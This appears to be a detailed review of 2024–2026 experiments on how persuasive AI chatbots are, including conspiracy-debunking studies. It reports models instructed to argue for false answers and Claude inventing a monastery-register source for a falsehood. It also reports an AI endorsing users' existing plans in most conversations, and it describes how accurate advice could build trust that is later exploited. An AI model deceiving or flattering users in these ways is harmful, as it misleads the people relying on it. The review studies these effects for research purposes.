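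The team banned web searches and AI tools, but anyone taking the quiz at home could search for Ederle in seconds. The forecasting questions guarded against this, because nobody could look up the share index for February 24. But the persuaders didn't know the answers either, so the team gave them the trend over the previous two weeks, and counted arguing for that trend as truthful and arguing against it as deceptive. The trend held on 14 of the 18 forecasting questions, so the "truthful" side was wrong on the other four.

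Everyone earned £5. A £10 bonus went to the 50 most persuasive human persuaders, the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had chatted, and the 25 most accurate of those who had worked alone. Such rewards matter because an AI looks better than it is when compared with people who have no reason to try. Liu and colleagues cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person, as an earlier comparison without such rewards. But the bonus averaged only about £1.40 per persuader, and the human persuaders wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The experiment therefore compares Claude with mildly motivated amateurs. In a later study, AI still persuaded more than experts competing for £1,000 bonuses, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship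 Debaters*.

### Why compliance is not a shift

The team's main measure is compliance, the share of answers that match the side the persuader argued for.

| Persuasion | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 | 4.7 to 10.6 |
| Truthful | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 | 0.8 to 6.1 |
| Deceptive | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 | 5.9 to 14.8 |

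Claude beat the human persuaders when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. Its 88.6% compliance rate includes people who would have chosen the assigned answer without any persuasion. For example, one question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", and a persuader assigned to argue for Neil could get nearly perfect compliance by saying nothing.

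People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. A persuader who said nothing would therefore have had about 70% compliance when assigned the correct answers and about 30% when assigned the incorrect ones. That 40-point gap accounts for nearly all of the 43-point gap between Claude's compliance rates for truthful and deceptive persuasion, so the high rate for truthful persuasion mostly reflects what people already knew.

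The team did not ask participants for an answer before the chat, so we can't tell how much any one person's answers changed. Comparing them with the solo group gives an estimate of the average change in answers, in percentage points.

| Group | Answers correct | Difference from solo group |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, truthful | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Humans, truthful | 78.0% | +7.8 |
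| Claude, deceptive | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Humans, deceptive | 62.4% | −7.8 |

So truthful persuasion by Claude corrected about 12 answers in every hundred, and deceptive persuasion spoiled about 15. (Subtracting 70.2 from the 88.6% compliance rate would give 18 instead of 12, but that mixes two ways of scoring. On forecasts, compliance counts agreement with the trend, while accuracy counts what actually happened.)

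The overall compliance rates have a simpler baseline of 50%. Persuaders argued for each side about equally often, so a persuader who said nothing would match half of all answers, whatever people knew. Compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with humans, so Claude moved about 17.5 answers in every hundred to its side and the humans about 9.9. Claude therefore changed nearly 1.8 times as many answers as the humans did, although the compliance rates themselves are fairly close.

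### Did the truth have an advantage?

The truth advantage, which is how much more persuaders shifted people when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one, was −2.9 points for Claude (12.2 − 15.1) and zero for the human persuaders. The standard errors on Claude's two shifts were 2.0 and 2.6 points, so the −2.9 could easily be chance.

Points are not the only reasonable way to compare the two directions, though. Only 30 answers in a hundred were wrong to begin with, and truthful persuasion corrected about 41% of those. Of the 70 that were right, deceptive persuasion spoiled about 22%. By that measure the truth did have an advantage. In odds there is almost no difference. The solo group's odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1. Claude roughly doubled them to 4.7 to 1 when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them to 1.2 to 1 when it argued against it. (These are the odds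 for a group's answers, not anyone's credence.)

The solo group is also an imperfect baseline because its members could move on after 20 seconds, while those with a partner had to wait at least two minutes. Some of the gain under truthful persuasion might come from thinking longer. If two minutes of thought raised accuracy by 3 points, for example, the real effects of Claude's persuasion would be a gain of 9.2 points and a drop of 18.1 points.

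The average of the two effects doesn't have this problem, because the same people faced both kinds of persuasion under the same time limits. Claude's partners were right 27.3 points more often when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it, so it moved them an average of 13.7 points in each direction. Human persuaders moved their partners an average of 7.8 points. The experiment gives good evidence of how much Claude moved people, and how much more it moved them than human persuaders did, but weaker evidence on whether arguing for the truth or against it moved them more.

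*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reported that truthful persuasion raised quiz takers' earnings and deceptive persuasion lowered them. The evidence for this is indirect, because each person with a partner faced both kinds of persuasion and their bonus depended on all ten answers together. The number of bonuses was also fixed in advance, so persuasion could change who won them but not quiz takers' total earnings. The experiment directly measured accuracy. Across truthful and deceptive persuasion combined, quiz takers paired with Claude answered about 69% of questions correctly, almost the same as people working alone.

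### Forecasts and easy questions

Liu and colleagues thought people might be easier to persuade about the future, where they have to guess, than about facts they may already know. The results appear at first to support this. Participants complied with Claude's deceptive persuasion 40.0% of the time on trivia and illusion questions. Forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, so the overall compliance rate of 45.7% implies a rate of roughly 57% on forecasts.

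But truthful persuasion showed the opposite pattern, with compliance of 94.0% on trivia and illusion questions and an implied rate of about 78% on forecasts. Averaged across truthful and deceptive persuasion, compliance was about 67% for both kinds of question, so Claude moved about as many answers on one as on the other. The two compliance rates were closer together on forecasts because people had less knowledge favoring either answer.

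Claude's effects on accuracy are larger when the forecasts are left out. It raised accuracy by about 14 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by about 19 when arguing for wrong ones, compared with 8 and 9 for the humans. This difference is expected, since moving people toward a trend makes them right only when the trend holds.

The team also repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly. On the remaining questions, truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9, a truth advantage of +4.4 points, compared with −2.9 on the full quiz. Whether the truth advantage is positive or negative, when measured in points, depends on how many easy questions a quiz contains, because people have few wrong answers to correct on easy questions and many right ones to lose.

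The figures also imply that the persuaders misled many people on the easy questions. Compliance with Claude's deceptive persuasion was 50.2% without those 12 questions and 45.7% with them, so it was roughly 30% on the easy ones. Fewer than 10% of people got them wrong when answering alone. The same arithmetic gives about 17% for the human persuaders. Being talked out of something that nearly everyone knows is more worrying than being talked out of a guess about the share index. But a quiz may exaggerate the effect, since contestants have reason to suspect that an obvious answer is a trick.

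Without the easy questions, Claude's lead over humans in truthful persuasion shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its lead in deceptive persuasion stayed at nearly 10 points.

### More confident, no more accurate

After each question, quiz takers rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 66.5 for people working alone, 75.3 for those with a human partner and 78.9 for those with Claude. People paired with Claude were about 12 points more confident than people working alone, but no more accurate overall.

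These ratings concern whichever answer the person chose, so they do not show how far anyone's credence moved. The bonuses rewarded right answers, not well-judged confidence, so a careless rating did not reduce anyone's bonus. The averages also combine truthful and deceptive persuasion, so they do not show whether people were as confident in the false answers Claude persuaded them to choose as in the true ones. The extra time may also have raised confidence, but that would not explain why people paired with Claude were more confident than those paired with human persuaders.

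### Claude's influence declined during the quiz

Compliance with Claude fell over the ten questions, while compliance with human persuaders did not. To look for a cause, the team examined what happened after a persuader argued for a wrong answer when the quiz taker was highly confident of the right one. Compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after this happened. Expected compliance with a silent persuader is 50%, so Claude's influence above that baseline fell by roughly half. Compliance with human persuaders went from 60.0% to 59.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

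Quiz takers didn't learn the correct answers until the quiz was over, unlike participants in experiments that give feedback on an adviser's answers. So they could catch Claude lying only on topics they already knew about, but they seem to have become more doubtful of it on other topics too. One weakness of this exploratory analysis is that the questions after someone caught a lie came later in the quiz, when compliance with Claude was falling anyway. General fatigue is unlikely to explain that fall, since it should have affected the human persuaders' partners too.

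The team found tentative evidence that what the persuaders wrote mattered more than whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. At the end, 91% of Claude's partners correctly identified it as an AI. About half of those with a human partner also thought they had been talking to an AI, and they complied about as often as those who knew their partner was a person. The comparison was too small to settle whether people dismiss a machine more readily than a person.

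The decline suggests that, outside the laboratory, people may stop listening to a chatbot that often lies about familiar things. That offers them less protection against a chatbot that lies only about things they can't check. The random draw in this quiz made Claude lie about half the time, more often than a sensible deceiver would.

### The second study, with DeepSeek v3

In a follow-up with 559 new participants, the persuader was the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. The team replaced the forecasts with six statements about finance and twelve about conspiracies. Half of the conspiracy statements were true, including the statement that the US Public Health Service lied for decades about treating Black men with syphilis. The false ones included the claim that a Hollywood studio staged the moon landings.

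The solo group was right 75.3% of the time. Truthful persuasion by DeepSeek raised this by 8.3 points to 83.6%, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points to 57.8%. Here the deceptive effect was larger in odds as well as in points, so it isn't fully explained by the solo group having more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. But the solo group could again move on sooner than the others, so it remains uncertain how much of the gap between the two persuaded groups came from each kind of persuasion.

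The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the team compared DeepSeek with the humans and Claude from the first study, on the trivia and illusion questions that both studies used.

| Persuader | Truthful compliance | Deceptive compliance | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 62.6% |
| Humans | 89.8% | 28.2% | 59.3% |

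DeepSeek's lead over humans was statistically significant only for deceptive persuasion. Participants were recruited in two separate rounds, so small differences between the models could reflect differences between the two groups of people. Still, the results give no reason to assume that every capable language model of that time was clearly more persuasive than an amateur working for a small bonus.

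### Did conviction make the difference?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. To test this, they counted "maximizers" and "hedges" in the persuaders' messages. Maximizers were eight words that express the highest degree, such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Hedges were cautious expressions such as "maybe" and "probably". Claude used more maximizers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders.

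A mediation analysis then estimated how much of Claude's lead in compliance came through its greater use of maximizers. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per hundred words than humans did, and each additional maximizer per hundred words went with about 10.4 points more compliance. Multiplying the two gives about 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8). Claude's total lead was about 8 points, so if the analysis is right, maximizers account for roughly a fifth of it.

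It is doubtful that the word itself persuaded people. Claude wrote about 700 words to each quiz taker, so 0.15 more per hundred words is roughly one extra "absolutely" in the whole quiz. One word can hardly have persuaded people, though it might be a sign of a generally emphatic style. The causation could also run the other way, because a persuader may well reply "absolutely" when the quiz taker has just agreed. The team warns that it counted words without considering how the persuaders used them.

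The word list is also a poor measure of conviction. It leaves out "definitely". In its sample chat about Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, Claude used that word twice and none of the eight maximizers. Hedging did not predict compliance either, although avoiding "maybe" should convey as much conviction as saying "totally".

DeepSeek is a further problem for the theory, because it used maximizers more often than Claude did but persuaded less. The team proposes that conviction might still have helped DeepSeek while something else about its messages made them less persuasive, but that other factor would also need explaining. In a later contest between AI and expert persuaders, conviction did not account for the AI's lead.

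The idea does fit the decline in Claude's influence, because an emphatic claim persuades someone who doesn't know the answer but discredits the speaker when the listener knows it is false. A human persuader who wrote "new Zealand sounds better" had less credibility to lose because the claim was tentative.

A rival explanation is that Claude gave people more reasons. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2024), people who judged machine-generated arguments markedly preferred those based on knowledge. That study measured opinions about arguments, not changes of belief, but its finding fits some of the quiz chats. Claude told one quiz taker, falsely, that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation. When asked for its source, it cited the registers of an Augustinian monastery in Erfurt. A human persuader defending the same falsehood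 said only that the man's name was "Luther Martin".

In the mediation analysis, the number of words accounted for more of Claude's lead than maximizers did. It accounted for about 4.8 points when the team considered all the factors together. The 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so this could be chance, and word counts don't show whether the extra words were reasons or padding. An experiment could separate the explanations. The model would make the same factual claims at the same length to everyone, but use emphatic wording with a randomly chosen group and cautious wording with the rest.

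## Repeated advice from an assistant that is always right or always wrong

In the paid quiz, participants followed Claude's advice less often as the questions went on. But Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time with everyone, so the quiz can't show how people treat an assistant with a particularly good or bad record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues vary that record. Each participant has five conversations with the same assistant, which is right every time, half the time or never in the first four. Only some participants learn the correct answer after each conversation.

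Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half of the questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. For one, they had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). The team wanted difficult questions, and students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Even when people were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

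They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (GPT-5 in the fourth experiment), for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers gave the model an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Participants knew they were talking to "an advisor" that might be wrong. Unlike the quiz takers, they earned nothing extra for correct answers.

### How the researchers chose the questions

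The first four conversations established the assistant's record as either always right or always wrong. They covered questions that the participant had answered very confidently, some correctly and some incorrectly, and the assistant agreed with the participant on two of them. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's initial answer, whichever record it had established.

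In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant felt very unsure about, with average confidence of 21% and 23%. The assistant argued for the truth with about half of the participants and for a falsehood with the rest. In the third experiment, the final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The fourth again used questions that participants had answered confidently, half of them correctly and half incorrectly.

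These choices limit which comparisons between true and false advice are fair. An assistant that is always right argues only for true answers in the first four conversations, so if it persuades more people, the reason could be either the truth of its answers or its record. The first conversation avoids this problem because the assistant has no record yet. The final questions of experiments 1, 2 and 4 avoid it too, because the researchers varied truth and record separately. The final question of experiment 3 can't show whether true advice is more persuasive than false advice.

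### With and without the correct answers

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the final question.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
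| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People learned to distinguish a good assistant from a bad one only when they received feedback. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong assistant even persuaded more people (48%) than the consistently right one (38%), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

The assistant with the perfect record was wrong on this last question, so 67% of the people who had learned to trust it gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. It is reasonable to trust a source that has been right four times out of four, but someone who wanted to mislead people could exploit that trust by having a chatbot give accurate advice until the one question that mattered.

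Unsure people often change their answers without prompting, so the 61% in the first experiment and the 21% in the third are not directly comparable. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of an unprompted switch as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the person's initial confidence as a fraction. This comes to about 40% in the first experiment and 3% in the third. With the consistently wrong assistant, switching therefore exceeded the estimate by about 21 points in the first experiment and 18 in the third, though the excess in the third was not quite statistically significant.

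The researchers calculated the chance rate from a formula because no group answered twice without advice. The lack of such a group matters because they selected people's most and least confident answers, which would tend to move toward the average when people were asked again. This drift is probably small for confident answers, since only 6% of people who had received feedback adopted the wrong answer when an assistant with a record of errors merely stated it.

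Trust seems to start high and fall when people see evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a clear increase.

Students sometimes noticed errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, students without feedback judged the always-wrong assistant to be wrong more often than the always-right one, yet followed both equally on the final question. Students with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice when unsure. They thought it about equally likely that the assistant was making honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

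Quiz takers, by contrast, seem to have grown warier of Claude without feedback, after it lied about things they knew. Jones and colleagues used puzzles that even confident people often got wrong, and they had every assistant agree with the participant equally often. Participants therefore couldn't judge an assistant by how often it agreed with them, as people who are usually right can on familiar subjects. The experiments may understate how well people detect a bad adviser on subjects they know.

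The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, mostly women in their early twenties. The first two kept 123 and 128 participants. The third kept 420 but divided them among eight groups of 39 to 61. The large effect of feedback is fairly reliable because it appeared in both comparisons, but differences of ten points between single groups are not.

### Bare hints and human advisers

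Half of the participants in the third experiment had no conversation with the assistant and saw only one line naming the answer it said was correct, without a reason. On the final question, 17% of them adopted the assistant's answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it. This suggests that the weight people gave to numbers without explanations in the forecasting experiments may understate the influence of a chatbot that can explain its answers.

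People also followed hints more often when the assistant had a good record. When people got feedback, 25% followed a hint from an assistant that had always been right, compared with 6% for one that had always been wrong. On the team's main measure, the record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. People may have just learned whether the assistant's answer was a reliable signal, without forming any deeper bond with it over the five conversations.

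The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers in conversations with 263 American adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a human. Both figures include the roughly two in five conversations in which the adviser and participant agreed from the start, so participants would have ended up with the answer of an adviser who said nothing at least 40% of the time. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and humans 50%.

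Only GPT-5 clearly benefited from a good record. On the final question, it persuaded 90% of people after being right every time and 55% after being right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. One likely reason is that the human advisers, who were ordinary participants, often explained correct answers badly. For example, one told a partner that the helium in the balloon "makes it defy gravity". Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were defending the correct answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

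### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage by pooling 677 first and final conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from the model's record whether it was telling the truth. The model persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The gap depended heavily on how confident people had been. The table gives the predictions of the team's statistical model.

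| Initial confidence | Persuaded to leave a wrong answer | Persuaded to leave a right answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | about 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | about 17 points |

These points are shares of people who switched answers, not changes in credence. The confidence ratings also have to be converted to credences. The team's formula for chance switching treats 0% confidence as a coin toss, so 50% confidence becomes a credence of 75% and 90% confidence becomes 95%. This conversion is rough because some participants may have used 50% to mean a pure guess.

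Confidence protected people against abandoning a right answer much more than a wrong one. A person who is confidently right may know why the answer is right and be able to find the flaw in a false argument. The protection was still weak, since the model predicts that six in ten people who were right and 90% confident would abandon their answer.

In the quiz, the size of the truth advantage depended partly on how many answers were right to begin with. This analysis avoids that problem because everyone in it started out disagreeing with the assistant. It also helps explain why findings on the truth advantage differ, since researchers who choose questions people are unsure about should expect to find little advantage. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because persuasion for and against conspiracy theories was about equally effective even among people with definite views, as the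 next section describes.

Discussion seems to be necessary for true answers to persuade more people than false ones. In the third experiment's early rounds without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for true answers and 48% when it argued for false ones. Bare hints persuaded 25% when they gave true answers and 32% when they gave false ones. Some falsehoods are hard to defend under questioning. One puzzle described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 was told to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations.

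When the conversations in which the model conceded are excluded, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence becomes stronger. The team also points out that the true answer was usually the one the model would have given if nobody had told it what to argue. The model might therefore have been more persuasive when arguing for the truth because it was defending what it had learned in training. If so, a model that had learned an error could be more persuasive when arguing for that error.

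The human advisers provide some evidence against that explanation. They defended a true answer about as successfully when they had initially got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%). On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The advantage of defending the truth was therefore larger for humans, but that difference could be chance.

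### How far feedback helps

Other experiments confirm that people can learn from feedback if they get enough of it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people only an AI's stated confidence, asked them to judge whether the AI was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 judgments. In the group with an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgments to 87% in the last ten. In another group, the AI was right more often when it stated low confidence. Participants' accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned the pattern well.

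People often do not revise their opinion of an AI even when they see its mistakes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people rated, after each of 30 tasks with feedback, how likely an AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the rating did not change. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, so an unchanged rating does not prove that they learned nothing.

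People often follow wrong advice even when they are paid for correct answers. In *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that sometimes produced wrong answers. Among those who consulted it, 20% rejected its wrong advice. That rose to 42% when the researchers paid for correct answers and told people immediately whether each answer was right. Most still followed the wrong advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice that was almost always wrong made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when accuracy earned them money.

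In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant that was always wrong lost no influence over participants who received no feedback. People rarely get any feedback on contested questions, such as whether to raise a petrol tax, so someone who uses a chatbot mainly for such questions has little chance of discovering from experience that it is unreliable.

It would be a mistake to apply these percentages to politics and ethics, though, because many people have political loyalties or moral commitments that a chatbot would have to overcome. Jones and colleagues are also unsure whether their results extend to these subjects. Two other studies from 2026 examine advice and discussion on subjects where people's values matter.

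### Advice about a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with real money and no correct answer. In this November study, people entered a lottery with a £97 prize and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

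People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, with standardised differences of about 0.9 to 1. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The title also says that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", but the results don't justify so strong a claim. AI advice could plausibly have changed the average donation by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1 compared with no advice, based on the reported averages and test statistic.

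The study also didn't test persuasion as the other experiments did, because nobody told the advisers to argue for an amount. When advisers did suggest an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The AI endorsed what the person was already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Advice that mostly endorses people's plans is unlikely to change the average donation much. When asked directly how to divide the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so its advice depended heavily on the person it was talking to.

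People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but the two groups donated similar amounts on average. This is another reason not to treat ratings of persuasiveness as measurements of persuasion.

### Four weekly conversations

Each of the experiments above took place in a single sitting. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 Italian adults who talked to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model throughout and discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Conversations lasted ten turns, and the researchers told the model to point out fallacies in the person's arguments.

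In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked participants after each conversation to rate from 1 to 100 how strong their initial arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their views. Highly convinced people mostly remained so throughout the four weeks, and ratings typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next. Many people still reported that their opinion had changed considerably. The researchers interpret these reports as a sense of having been influenced, which need not involve a lasting change of belief.

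The study provides only weak evidence that repeated conversations fail to persuade. It took no rating before the first conversation, so the ratings would look just as stable if that conversation had changed people's views and the change had lasted. It also had no group that answered the questions without talking to an AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, so those who found the chats annoying or unconvincing may have dropped out.

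People who trusted language models more at the start reported changing their opinions more, and trust was among the strongest predictors. This fits the idea that trust makes people easier to influence, but people who like chatbots may also be more willing to credit them with changing their minds. The paper's title says that models can persuade "only" susceptible people, but a correlation with self-reported change can't establish that. A stronger test would combine the two designs, with beliefs rated before the first conversation, a control group, and assistants whose accuracy the researchers vary over several weeks.

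## Conspiracy beliefs argued down and argued up

Conspiracy beliefs have a reputation for persisting no matter how much evidence contradicts them. One influential explanation is that they meet a psychological need, so facts make little difference. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too weak and too generic. Few people know enough to answer the particular evidence that convinces a believer, but a language model is trained on text about nearly every well-known theory and can tailor its reply.

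### The 2024 study

The team asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Participants rated their confidence in the theory before and after. The published article reports two experiments with 2,190 believers. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

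The 20% is relative to the starting rating, so someone who began at 80 would end at 64. Costello and colleagues reused some of the 2024 data in *Just the Facts*, and its figures imply that ratings in the first experiment fell about 16 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Only that experiment had follow-ups, at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the change lasted comes from the smaller of the two samples.

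### Errors in the published data

In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Such a notice warns readers while a journal checks a problem, and is less serious than a retraction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults that made some of the article's exact figures hard to reproduce. The published code did not screen participants as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public data file.

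The screening problem was potentially more serious, since the main result is an average over "believers" and depends on who counts as one. The researchers reran the analysis from the raw data and told the journal that the results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello says that no conclusion would change, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the findings in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

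On September 29, 2026, the researchers added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and present after two months. *Science* does not appear to have announced the outcome of its own evaluation.

The correction keeps the original statistical method and rules for the follow-up, so it shows that the faulty file did not create the result, but it doesn't test whether other reasonable choices would change it. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* is more reassuring because it found a 13-point effect with different participants and a newer model. The evidence that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories no longer depends on the 2024 data, although the same researchers ran most of the later experiments.

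Responses varied widely around this average fall. The team also put its chatbot on a public website, and Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the ratings of visitors who finished the conversation. About 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings was 100% before and 100% after. The site had no control group, its users were mostly Democrats with degrees, and about a third of visitors asked the researchers not to use their data. Some visitors also started at 0%, so their ratings could not fall. The figures are weak evidence of the size of the chatbot's effect, but they suggest that some people become more certain of their theory after an attempt to debunk it, or at least give it a higher rating.

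### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 study could not show which feature of the conversation changed people's minds. Participants might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, warmed to a patient listener, or been worn down by long answers. For *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues created versions of the conversation that each lacked one of these features. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

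| Version of the conversation | Average fall in credence, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. In it, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims and first responders. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim each, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

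The 3.8-point drop may overstate the effect of such appeals, because the first experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among controls. If it would have fallen that much anyway in the first, the conversation without evidence lowered belief by about 2.4 points and the original conversation by about 9.5. Removing evidence and reasoning would then have eliminated roughly three quarters of the effect.

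The similar results in the other rows are weaker evidence, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. Warning people that the AI is trying to change their minds might reduce the effect by two or three points, and this experiment would probably have missed that. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

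The brief version was at least as persuasive as the original, with about half as many words and a third fewer claims. Perhaps people need an answer to the specific point that convinced them, and further facts add little once they have it.

The second experiment tested whether lowering belief requires a conversation. A single message, written by GPT-5.2 in reply to the person's own reasons for the belief, lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. The team estimates that the message achieved 79% of the conversation's effect relative to the control group, with an interval from 58% to 101%. In the experiments on repeated advice, by contrast, people followed a one-line hint far less often than advice they could discuss. But the hint gave no reasons and this message gave many, so the reasons may matter more than the chance to reply.

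Most people who believed a conspiracy theory still believed it afterward. Among those who began with a rating above 50, 23% fell below 50 after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The average rating afterward was 66, still on the "true" side of the scale.

Deference to AI seems to play a small part. When the team pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average moved by nearly 11 points. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the same kind of dialogue worked about equally well when people believed they were talking to a human expert.

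Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared facts with values more directly in a study of 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One version of the chatbot tailored its arguments to the information each person had given, and another tailored them to the person's values. Both lowered confidence in the claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Both versions also fact-checked the claims, so this result does not show that an appeal to values would work alone.

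Chatbots may also be able to weaken conspiracy beliefs without presenting evidence against them. The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory, and they became less convinced of it. *Just the Facts* did not test this approach. Its version without evidence relied on stories and sympathy rather than asking people how they knew their theory was true.

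### Theories about events still unfolding

After a shocking event, conspiracy theories spread before anyone has gathered the facts to refute them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They included 472 and 1,042 participants, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about these events. Some had a conversation with a Gemini model that was meant to change their minds, some read a list of 15 facts with sources, and the rest debated cats versus dogs with the model.

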